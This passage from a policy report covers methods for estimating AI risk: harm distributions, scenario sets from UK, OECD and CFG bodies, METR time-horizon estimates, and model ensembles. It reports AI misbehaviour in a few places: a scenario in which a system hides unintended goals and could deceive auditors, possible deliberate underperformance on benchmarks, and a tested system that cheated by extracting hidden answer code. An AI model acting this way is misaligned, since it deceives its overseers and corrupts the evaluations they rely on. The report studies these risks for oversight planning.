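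Suppose also that each factor follows a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. Each factor is then as likely to be double its median as half of it, and the distribution has a long tail of high values. The medians are about 32 attacks, a 3.2 per cent success rate and £100 million of damage, which multiply to a median yearly harm of about £100 million.

The mean is much higher. Measured on the logarithms, the standard deviations of the three factors are about 0.70, 0.70 and 1.40. If the factors are independent, the combined standard deviation is

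σ = √(0.70² + 0.70² + 1.40²) ≈ 1.71

and the mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), or about £435 million. The 90 per cent interval runs from about £6 million to £1.7 billion. About four-fifths of the distribution lies below the mean, and the highest 5 per cent of outcomes account for just over half of it.

The factors may well not be independent. A more capable AI system could bring more attacks, a higher success rate and greater damage all at once, and attackers tend to copy attacks that work. The table shows the effect of correlation between the logarithms of the factors:

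| | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median yearly harm | £100m | £100m | £100m |
| Mean yearly harm | £435m | £1.5bn | £5bn |
| 90 per cent interval | £6m to £1.7bn | £2m to £4.6bn | £1m to £10bn |

A safeguard that costs £300 million a year and prevents 60 per cent of the harm pays for itself only if the mean harm is at least £500 million. If the factors are independent, the mean is £435 million, which is too low. A correlation of just 0.06 between the factors raises the mean enough to justify the safeguard, even though the experts' answers about each factor stay the same. The correlation can also be negative, for example if heavy losses lead companies to improve their defences, and the mean would then be below £435 million.

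The top of the damage range matters just as much. Raising it from £1 billion to £10 billion increases the mean to about £4.7 billion if the factors are independent. Narrowing the range to between £50 million and £200 million leaves the median unchanged but cuts the mean to about £180 million. A simulated expert who gives a narrower range can therefore lower the estimated risk without believing that AI makes attacks less harmful.

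SaferAI's models account for some of the dependence, because all the factors depend on benchmark results. But they do not represent how a higher success rate tends to attract more attackers. The usual remedy is a copula, a formula that makes factors move together while leaving each one's range unchanged. In a discussion of their essay *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the modellers say they left copulas out because experts would have had to estimate even more numbers. An analyst can instead run the model with correlations of 0 and 0.5, and ask experts about correlation only if the preferred option changes.

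The tails are harder to fix because a PERT distribution has a maximum, and adding runs cannot produce a loss above it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find extreme events hard to judge intuitively, and recommend modelling the tails separately.

### How much uncertainty to show

A full distribution of harm takes months of work, and many decisions can do without one. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, distinguishes six levels of treating uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues summarise them for AI, and the right-hand column below applies them to oversight decisions:

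| Level | What the analyst provides | Oversight decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The name of a hazard | Whether developers must test for it or report it |
| 1 | The worst possible loss | Whether the government needs a power to halt an activity at all |
| 2 | A plausible upper limit on the loss, for the people most exposed | How much emergency capacity or insurance to require |
| 3 | A single best estimate | Routine choices about frequent, moderate harms, such as how often to audit |
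| 4 | A risk curve, giving the probability that losses exceed each amount | Whether a release stays within a numerical risk limit |
| 5 | A family of risk curves, showing how far experts or data sources differ | Whether to halt a release when experts disagree, or wait for more evidence |

The earlier audit formula is at level 3, so it gives a single estimate. It would be a poor basis for deciding whether to halt a release, because a single estimate does not show how likely the rare, severe outcomes are.

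One aviation rule needs level 4. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures preventing safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. An AI regulator could set a similar limit on the yearly probability of a very large loss. Paté-Cornell, in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, argues that a decision-maker's preferences should not influence the risk estimates themselves. A cautious minister should therefore set a stricter limit without changing the analyst's probabilities.

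Level 5 separates chance from lack of knowledge. In the worked example, the median values imply an average of one successful attack a year. Even if those values were exactly right, about 37 per cent of years would have no successful attack, and no research could change that. The range from £6 million to £1.7 billion reflects lack of knowledge, which research could reduce. A single curve at level 4 combines the two, so an official cannot tell whether waiting for better evidence would help.

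The cyber study's simulation samples only the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, and its results are estimates of average yearly harm. An official could use them to find the probability that average yearly losses exceed $1 billion, but not the probability of losing $1 billion next year. For that, an analyst would have to add a second layer of sampling that simulates individual attacks. The methodology paper lists this as a possible extension.

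Touzet and colleagues recommend aiming for the higher levels when the stakes are high. That makes sense when deciding whether to halt, since a mistake in either direction could do serious harm. But if a safeguard is cheap and the worst case is catastrophic, level 1 may be enough. Touzet and colleagues also found that all five industries they reviewed, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for unacceptable events.

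### The objection of false precision

Critics of such models say that multiplying expert guesses by computer does not make them more reliable. A figure such as £435 million looks like a measurement, and officials may give it more weight than it deserves. Touzet and colleagues recognise this tendency and call it quantitative bias. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers in their cyber study, but they think the results can help with relative comparisons, such as which risks to tackle first.

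The modellers reply that officials will make judgements about probability anyway. Nobody can say what evidence would disprove an official's claim that a risk is "significant", but if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, analysts know they need to revise it. Experts who disagree about the total can also go through the model's stages to find where their estimates differ.

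Nuclear power offers some support for putting probabilities on harm. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes the history of WASH-1400, a study that estimated the probability of severe reactor accidents. At the outset, one technical adviser doubted that anyone should attempt the study before knowing how to do it properly. Critics attacked the report when it appeared in 1975, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected some of its findings in 1979. But because its assumptions were explicit, reviewers could challenge particular data and modelling choices, and later studies could build on the work.

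For AI, there is only a little evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. In one test, SaferAI falsified three of 12 probabilities, and the reasons given for those three, before sending all 12 to an expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one person and figures for attacks without AI, where experience is a better guide. Researchers also found the ambiguity in the ransomware question because the estimates and reasons were on record.

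The reply is right that a stated number is easier to correct than an unstated one, but the correction may be slow. Reviewers can find a misread question in an afternoon, whereas a wrong estimate of a disaster's probability could stand for decades, because a disaster that has not happened is compatible with almost any small probability. Stating a range does not fully answer the objection either, because many of the simulated experts' ranges that Lorenz and Fritz could check were too narrow.

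An official can still use the estimates by comparing them with a switching value, the mean harm above which a safeguard pays for itself. In the worked example, this is £500 million. The estimate of £435 million is below that, but it is so close and so sensitive to correlation that it gives no real basis for rejecting the safeguard. If the safeguard cost £10 million, the switching value would be about £17 million, and the doubts about correlation would hardly matter.

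### Paths that nobody listed

Better estimates for the paths to harm in a Bayesian network cannot make up for a path the network leaves out. The network can include a "leak" term, the probability that harm comes about in some way the diagram does not show. SaferAI set this term to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that its list of paths was incomplete.

In the earlier ransomware example, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of an unlisted way into the network. The chance of a successful attack rises only from 3.4 to 3.8 per cent, because the gang still has to spread through the network and encrypt the files. If the unlisted path instead bypasses all three stages, for instance by corrupting the company's backups and live files through a supplier, the same 5 per cent raises the total to 8.2 per cent. To choose between these figures, an analyst would need to know which stages the unlisted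 path bypasses, but nobody has described that path.

Analysts' choice of scenarios can widen this gap. SaferAI favoured attacks with a historical record, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the selection against new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with a self-spreading program. They defend the choice by arguing that such attacks probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That argument is reasonable for setting next year's cybersecurity budget but weak for a law that will take two years to come into force.

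A single missing cause can also affect every scenario. All nine cyber models depend on benchmark results being accurate. If an AI system deliberately underperforms in tests, or testers fail to bring out its full abilities, every estimate will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that, once a model includes this possibility, the probability assigned to it will affect the estimate more than any other input. Analysts could add this possibility to the network as a common cause, and compare the totals with actual losses to look for signs of other missing causes. If they cannot defend any probability for the causes still missing, officials will have to compare options without an agreed one.

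## Building scenarios without probabilities

Officials who have no agreed probability for a harm can still use a set of scenarios to ask how each option would work out in several futures. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and civil servants on scientific evidence, has published two such sets about AI in 2030. It describes its method in enough detail for others to copy or criticise it.

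### From uncertainties to scenarios

The first set is GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The office prepared it quickly for the November 2023 AI Safety Summit, with advice from over 70 experts, but did not publish it until April 2025.

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the second set, explains how the team made the first. The team first chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and are hard to foresee: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. For each, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030, which gave 32 combinations. It discarded those whose outcomes could not plausibly occur together, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a narrative for each.

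The discarding step uses general morphological analysis, a method for problems with many interacting factors that are hard to quantify. Analysts check whether each pair of outcomes from different uncertainties could occur in the same future. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 40 such pairs, and ruling out one pair removes all eight combinations that contain it. At this size, an analyst could almost as easily judge all 32 combinations one by one. The method saves much more work with six uncertainties and five outcomes each, where 375 comparisons cover 15,625 combinations.

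The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, used the same method and published some of its reasons for discarding combinations. CFG started with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations. It then removed the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy.

CFG discarded the pairing of an arms race between the United States and China with the absence of AI systems that can at least triple the speed of AI research. It reasoned that governments would not treat AI as so urgent without such gains. But governments might race because they expect those gains, so another team could reasonably judge the politics differently.

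In a second case, CFG implicitly assumed that the leading developer would be American. It ruled out futures without an international agreement where one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. These conditions look more like a contradiction than those in the first case, but they could both be true if the leading developer were Chinese.

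CFG also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI systems and no large-scale misuse follows. It did so because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it thought these futures unlikely. An official who used the remaining scenarios to judge a ban on publishing weights would see the harm the ban might prevent, but much less of the benefit it might destroy. Anyone commissioning a set of scenarios should therefore ask which ones were discarded and why.

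### The five UK scenarios of 2026

For the June 2026 update, GO-Science used six uncertainties, having separated job displacement from adoption after peer review. It scores each from 1 to 5, with the ends marking the plausible range for 2030. GO-Science says it used the same method as before, but it reports no new count of combinations and no new vote. The result is again five scenarios, which it groups into three trajectories for AI capability:

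| Capability trajectory | Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Progress slows | Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Progress continues | Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Progress continues | Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
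| Progress takes off | Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(An annex gives Slow Burn 2 for access, not 3.)

On the first trajectory, AI systems outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Slow Burn, firms give them little autonomy and defences mostly keep up with attacks. In Open Frontier, freely available systems nearly match the best closed ones, which spreads the economic gains but also helps criminals and hostile states.

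On the second trajectory, AI systems match most people at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, the economy booms, people still supervise most work, and allied countries share safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, unemployment reaches recession levels, and much of the profit leaves the UK.

On the third trajectory, AI systems outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the Take-Off scenario, the leading system has acquired goals its developers did not intend and hides them, while governments competing for advantage dismiss warnings.

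An official can take option B from the earlier example, yearly independent audits of large developers, and ask how it would fare in each scenario. It would probably work in Slow Burn, where AI systems change less between audits. In Open Frontier, users could strip the safeguards from a published system after the auditors had approved it, and many developers might be too small or too far away to audit. In Transformation Economy, the auditors would depend on the cooperation of two foreign companies. The system in Take-Off deceives its own developers and could well deceive an auditor. Augmented Growth would suit option B better, since developers there can partly check how their systems reason. The official can then see, without estimating any probabilities, that option B needs a rule for published weights and a way to get access abroad.

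### How the OECD and CFG sets differ

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out the four OECD scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. These scenarios differ only in what AI systems can do. The UK scenarios also cover who controls the systems and how governments behave, so they are better suited to testing a whole oversight regime.

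The OECD scenarios describe capability in more detail. They use nine indicators, including language, problem solving, social interaction and physical manipulation. The OECD developed these indicators with over 50 outside experts. Each has five levels, and the fifth is equivalent to human ability. The best AI systems of late 2024 were at level 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress stalls, they remain at those levels in 2030. If it accelerates, they reach level 5 on seven indicators and level 4 on the two that concern robots and physical work.

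Hobbs and colleagues also estimate the time horizon of AI systems, meaning the length of software task that the systems could complete with a 50% success rate. For the lowest trajectory, they doubled the 2025 figure and held it there, which gave four hours in mid-2030. They used evidence up to October 2025, but GO-Science cites a measured time horizon of 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared. Progress could still stall from this higher level, but the OECD's four-hour figure is already too low for testing a policy.

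GO-Science avoids this problem by defining its scenarios mainly through comparison with human abilities. Even its lowest capability score means AI systems substantially better than those of 2026, so the UK set has no scenario in which progress stops altogether. An official would have to add one to find out whether a costly inspectorate would end up with nothing to do.

CFG's *The future of AI* has five core scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. They differ mainly in whether AI progresses quickly or gradually and whether one actor or many control its development. Each has two endings, so officials can see which event separates the two futures. In Plateau, for example, a leading company bets on a huge final training run. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, investment collapses, and society adapts to cheap and useful AI. In the other, the run succeeds,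 a rival publishes a comparable system, a research collective breaks its safeguards, and hackers use the unrestricted versions to launch a wave of attacks.

CFG quantifies its scenarios without assigning them probabilities. For instance, it assumes that the computation used in the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold a year in Takeoff. It advises readers to compare the trends rather than rely on any single value.

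The three sets are less independent than they look. GO-Science thanks Hobbs, among other outside experts, for advice or review, and he also contributed to CFG's work. GO-Science's account of robots in Take-Off repeats a sentence from the OECD's highest trajectory almost word for word. All three bodies consider both slow and very fast progress plausible, but because of these links, their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate findings would be.

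### Whether to attach likelihoods

None of the three bodies says how likely its scenarios are. GO-Science treats the question as out of scope and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. Hobbs and colleagues say the future of AI is too uncertain for them to assign probabilities. CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided not to because it wanted readers to take each possibility seriously and think about the decisions that lead to it. All three give reasons for leaving probabilities out, but none supports its choice with trials involving officials.

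There is also a technical reason not to assign probabilities to the scenarios. Probabilities that sum to 100 per cent have to refer to outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five scenarios, or to pass from one to another, so the probability of Slow Burn has no clear meaning. A detailed story is also very unlikely to come true as written. If it included six outcomes, each with a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be about 1.6 per cent.

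Leaving out probabilities creates a problem for an official who has to decide how much of a limited budget to spend on preparing for Take-Off. Without a stated likelihood, the official will assume one, perhaps without noticing. Treating the scenarios as equally likely is not neutral, because the probability of an outcome then depends on how many scenarios include it. Two of the five scenarios in the 2023 set had the highest capability score, so equal weights would give that outcome a 40 per cent chance. In the 2026 set the figure would be 20 per cent, mainly because GO-Science merged two overlapping scenarios, which is not evidence that rapid progress has become less likely.

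Analysts can attach likelihoods to the capability trajectories but not to the stories. If they define the trajectories by a measurable result in 2030, exactly one will occur, and forecasters can estimate the chance of each. Hobbs and colleagues come close to this when they report that the experts they consulted mostly expected performance matching the two middle trajectories but considered a much wider range plausible.

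An official can also ask how likely a take-off would have to be to change the choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that option C (audits before each major training run or release, with a power to halt) would cost £2 billion more than B if progress slows or continues. If progress takes off, C would leave the country £18 billion better off than B. C is then the better choice on average if the chance of a take-off is above 10 per cent. In the pilot study described earlier, specialist forecasters gave a median of 20 per cent for a similar acceleration, and generalists gave 8 per cent. The two groups would choose differently, so officials would know the disagreement was worth investigating.

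This arrangement keeps what is useful in both positions. Officials first test every option against every scenario, so they cannot dismiss Take-Off before seeing how it would affect their plans. They consider the forecasts only when deciding how much to spend.

### Leaving out UK policy

GO-Science also leaves anything the UK government might do out of its scenarios. If a scenario already included audits, an official could not use it to find out what audits would add. GO-Science calls this approach "policy off" and acknowledges that it is implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030.

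Comparing a new policy with a scenario that leaves out UK policy can make the new policy look better than it is. The business-as-usual benchmark in official appraisal includes the work of existing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Without that benchmark, an analyst may credit the policy with preventing harm that those bodies would have prevented anyway. GO-Science added to this bias in its 2023 scenarios by deliberately excluding largely benign futures. It introduced the Augmented Growth scenario in 2026 partly to give a more balanced picture.

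It is also difficult to keep one country's policy out of a global scenario. In the Augmented Growth scenario, allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI systems. The UK is one of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. An official using the scenario to test whether the UK should join such an agreement would find that it already has.

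A policy may also change the future it is meant for. For example, a power to halt training could lead developers to move abroad, which would change who controls the most capable systems. GO-Science asks users to consider whether their proposal makes some scenarios more likely, but the scores stay fixed unless users change them.

CFG, by contrast, treats an international treaty as an uncertainty outside policymakers' control. One of its nine questions is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, adopt a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful AI systems. This approach is reasonable for a small country with little influence over the outcome. For the European Union, the treaty is partly a policy choice, so its officials would need to test futures with and without their own participation.

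### What five scenarios leave out

GO-Science describes five of the 15,625 (5⁶) combinations that six five-point scales allow. Those figures overstate how much is left out, because a future that scores 4 for adoption will usually raise much the same problems as one that scores 5. If analysts distinguish only high from low, there are 64 combinations, and a consistency check would remove some of those. The number of missing combinations matters less than whether they include futures that would change a decision.

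GO-Science generally assumes in its scenarios that higher capability leads to higher adoption, because better systems have more uses and earn more trust. In the 2026 set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. GO-Science accepts that restricted access, law or culture could keep adoption low even if AI systems become very capable. Low adoption of very capable systems matters for oversight because the most dangerous systems might be running inside a few companies, with too little public use to produce incidents that would warn officials.

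GO-Science's 2023 set included Unpredictable Advanced AI, a scenario that scored 5 for capability but only 2 for use. It was the only scenario in either set to score 5 for both capability and access. GO-Science has since merged it into Take-Off, which has high adoption and restricted access.

GO-Science generally associates rapid progress with tighter corporate control, which would make systems that are both very capable and freely available less likely. But it also reports that downloadable systems currently match leading closed ones after about three months, and that this gap has narrowed despite rapid progress. Options B and C concentrate on large developers, so they may perform worst in the missing future, where very capable systems are freely available.

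With only five scenarios, it is also hard to tell which factor made a policy fail. The Take-Off scenario combines the fastest progress with the least secure AI systems. If option C failed there, an official could not tell whether the auditors were too slow or the system had deceived them, and these problems need different remedies.

Analysts can fill the worst gaps by hand as well as have a computer generate thousands of futures. They could rerun Take-Off with security raised to 4, then with access raised to 5, and see whether the preferred option changes. The OECD paper has eight variants of this kind. In one, called Forgetful AI, progress continues but the systems' memory lags behind their other abilities. GO-Science suggests adding shocks, such as the failure of a policy everyone expected to work. In its example, safety checks fail because nobody can test a general-purpose AI system in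 all its uses.

### How officials use the scenarios

The main argument for a small set of scenarios is that people will use it. CFG kept to about ten storylines to avoid overwhelming readers. GO-Science wants its five scenarios to be a shared baseline across government, and 13 departments and public bodies took part in the workshops for the update. If two departments both test their plans against the Open Frontier scenario, they can compare results, which would be difficult if each had written its own scenarios.

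A few scenarios are also enough to expose some weaknesses. If an option fails in one plausible future, officials have a reason to improve it, whatever would happen in the other 15,624. Success in all five scenarios is much weaker evidence, because the set may leave out the futures in which the option would fail.

Readers can still mistake a vivid story for a forecast or settle on the middle scenario. GO-Science states repeatedly that its scenarios are not predictions, but the order in which it presents them may encourage readers to pick the middle one. Augmented Growth comes third of five and has a middling capability score, so it looks moderate. It also has the highest scores for security and cooperation, along with an economic boom. An official who planned for it as a compromise would be planning for one of the best outcomes in the set.

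GO-Science says departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, but it does not name any policy that changed as a result. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so other experts found its scenarios useful, but this does not show that a government acted on them.

In the best-documented use, England's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the UK scenarios to look for weak points in its strategies and for actions that would make sense in several futures. It examined each scenario's effects on health services, social care, patients, staff and equity. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and revised them in response.

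The department used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. It took advanced AI as given, reasoning that the strategic question for health and care was how to deploy and govern it. This was a sensible way to look for the strains that advanced AI would cause, but it could not show what would happen if the health service relied on AI to fill staff shortages and progress then slowed, as in Slow Burn. In this exercise, the department had in effect given slow progress a probability of zero. A team that drops a scenario should record the reason in its assumptions log, where a reviewer can challenge it.

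## Combining models that disagree

Scenarios can show officials where an option might fail, but setting a budget or a start date usually requires a number. Several reasonable models may give widely different numbers, even when every analyst uses the same test results. Officials then have to choose one model, combine them, or find a decision that does not depend on which model they use.

### One set of tests, several time horizons

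The best-known time horizons come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It gives a system about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and compares its success with the time skilled humans need for each task. It then fits a curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the system's chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

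For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the curve gives about 12 hours. In a note of March 2026 on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) worked out what other choices would do to that figure:

| Analysis | 50 per cent time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use the same slope β for all AI systems | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
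| Correct for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only the tasks METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

Counting every short task as a success improves Opus 4.6's results but lowers its estimated time horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the curve shallower, and it then crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length. METR made this change only to show how sensitive the curve is. The more realistic alternatives also tend to lower the 50 per cent horizon of recent systems, but they often raise the 80 per cent horizon.

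The correction for task lengths is the least certain. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. The longest tasks are probably ranked as longest partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the best systems. METR could not rule out a true reduction anywhere between zero and 60 per cent.

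To compare the curves, METR left out one family of related tasks at a time, refitted each curve without it, and predicted the results for the omitted tasks. The curve with a common slope predicted best, but several others came close. METR thinks that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve and that a different set of tasks could often halve or double the result.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, so all the alternatives in the table fall inside it.

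The shape of the curve also affects the trend. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems with a curve that can bend, and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI systems as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

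GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025. Crossing this easy stretch may explain some of the rapid growth between them, but it cannot explain the growth from one hour to 12 hours over the following year.

### A disagreement about what to count

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system that often cheated. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated three time horizons from the same attempts:

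| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems.

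An official who wants to know how much legitimate work Sol can do would count cheating as failure. That could underestimate its ability, because a system that cheats on a task might also be able to solve it properly. Finding out would require a test that prevents cheating.

The three figures average at least 117 hours, which is not an answer to either question. An analyst should combine models only if they estimate the same thing.

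### Ways to combine models

The equally weighted average of n models is

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

It requires no record of past performance, but it counts two near-copies of a model twice.

If the models have made forecasts before, an analyst can give more weight to the models that were more accurate. One common rule makes each model's weight proportional to 1/MSE, where MSE is the mean squared error of its past forecasts. If there are two models and the first has four times the MSE of the second, their weights are 20 and 80 per cent.

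Bayesian model averaging starts with a prior probability for each model and updates it according to how well the model predicted the data:

wᵢ = P(Mᵢ) × P(D | Mᵢ) / Σⱼ [P(Mⱼ) × P(D | Mⱼ)]

P(Mᵢ) is the prior probability of model i, and P(D | Mᵢ) is the probability that model i assigned to the data D. Suppose two models have equal priors, and the first assigns each observation 1.1 times the probability that the second does. After 50 independent observations, the first model is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely as the second and gets 99 per cent of the weight.

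That is the right result if one of the two models is true. If both are wrong, the method almost discards the second model for being slightly worse, even though that model may include a cause the first leaves out. The weights also become extreme too quickly if the analyst treats related observations as independent.

When models give ranges, there are two ways to average them. The analyst can average the probabilities that the models give to each value, or average their quantiles, such as the values below which each model puts 5 and 95 per cent of its probability:

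Averaging probabilities: F(x) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(x)

Averaging quantiles: Q(p) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(p)

Fᵢ(x) is model i's probability that the result is x or less. Qᵢ(p) is the value below which model i puts probability p.

Suppose one model gives a 90 per cent interval of 200 to 400 days for AI systems to reach some level of ability, and a second gives 600 to 800 days. Averaging their quantiles gives 400 to 600 days, a range that is unlikely under both models. If each model's distribution is a bell curve, averaging the probabilities gives 222 to 778 days, with a 5 per cent chance that the true figure is between 400 and 600 days.

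Averaging probabilities makes more sense when the models rest on rival theories, at most one of which can be right. Averaging quantiles suits models that measure the same thing with different random errors, since it keeps the combined range from becoming too wide.

An analyst can also report every model's result without combining them. This lets officials see the full disagreement, but one badly built model can widen the range, and officials have to decide how much weight to give each model. The approach works best when the analyst also reports which option ranks highest under each model. If it is the same option every time, officials may not need an average.

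### A worked example with METR's doubling times

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks and reported how fast the time horizon was doubling. The result depends on which AI systems the analyst includes. A tenfold increase takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, doublings. The table applies this to growth from 16 hours, roughly the limit of what METR's tasks can measure reliably, to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work:

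| AI systems included | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196.5 days | 653 days |
| Released since 2023 | 130.8 days | 435 days |
| Released since 2024 | 88.6 days | 294 days |

The average of the three times is about 460 days. An analyst could equally average the growth rates, which are 1/196.5, 1/130.8 and 1/88.6 doublings a day. Their mean is one doubling every 125 days, and at that rate the increase takes about 415 days. A third option is to average the horizons that the trends predict for each date. That average reaches 160 hours after about 376 days, because the fastest trend contributes most of it.

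All three analysts weighted the same trends equally, so "equal weights" does not fully describe a method. A decision tool should also state which quantity it averages.

Whether the difference matters depends on the decision. The ministry in the earlier example needed two years to pass a law and recruit auditors. If it started when AI systems reached 16 hours, then under all three trends the systems would pass 160 hours before the auditors began work, so the ministry would not need to settle which trend is right. If it could prepare in one year, the auditors would be late only under the fastest trend, and better evidence about which trend is right would be worth gathering.

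The three trends are much less than three independent pieces of evidence. Every system in the shortest series also appears in the other two, and METR tested them all on the same tasks. If n equally good models have errors with correlation ρ, averaging them gives the same precision as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.8, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand models are worth no more than two.

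METR gives several reasons for caution about the trends. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. For systems released before 2023, it reused results from its older set of tasks. Changing the tasks was enough to shorten the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

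The trends also share the assumption that the doubling time stays constant. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve, because it had seen no slowdown and because small differences in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. These are good reasons to describe the past with an exponential, but they do not show that the doubling time will stay the same.

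An analyst can test this by varying the doubling time from a starting value of 130.8 days. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, growth from 16 to 160 hours takes 385 days. If each takes 10 per cent more, the same growth takes 489 days. After 1,308 days, however, the horizon is infinite in the first case and about 2,500 hours in the second.

A researcher on METR's original study made the same point in January 2026 about a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A single parameter for how the doubling time changes can move that model's date for fully automated coding between 2028 and 2050 (METR, 2026). There is little data on that parameter's value, so an ensemble for long-range decisions needs both models in which growth speeds up and models in which it slows down.

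### Tests of ensembles in epidemics

Epidemic researchers have tested combined forecasts much more thoroughly than AI forecasters have. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many teams in a common format. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared 27 models over about 18 months in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*.

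About two-thirds of the models were more accurate than a naive baseline. The hub's ensemble was among the most accurate and performed more consistently than individual models. But forecast errors were three to five times as large at 20 weeks ahead as at one week ahead.

*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) tested whether weighting teams' forecasts by past accuracy would improve the ensemble. The researchers found that an equally weighted median was a good choice for public health officials. Teams occasionally submitted forecasts far out of line with the data, and such outliers affect a median less than a mean. The best team in one period was also often not the best in the next. Weighting helped when some teams performed consistently well.

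The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub gave several teams the same assumptions, for example about vaccination, and asked them to project the pandemic months ahead. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 1.8 million of these projections with what happened. While the assumptions held, an ensemble that averaged the models' probabilities was more reliable than any single model. The assumptions stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until an unexpected variant of the virus arrived.

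Averaging can cancel errors that differ between models, but it cannot correct an assumption they all share. For example, if a set of AI forecasts all assume a steady supply of chips, averaging them would not correct the error caused by a shortage.

Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) tested a use closer to oversight in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*. They asked teams with 17 models to compare ways of reopening workplaces in a mid-sized US county early in the pandemic. The teams discussed their first results to clear up differences of interpretation, then reran their models.

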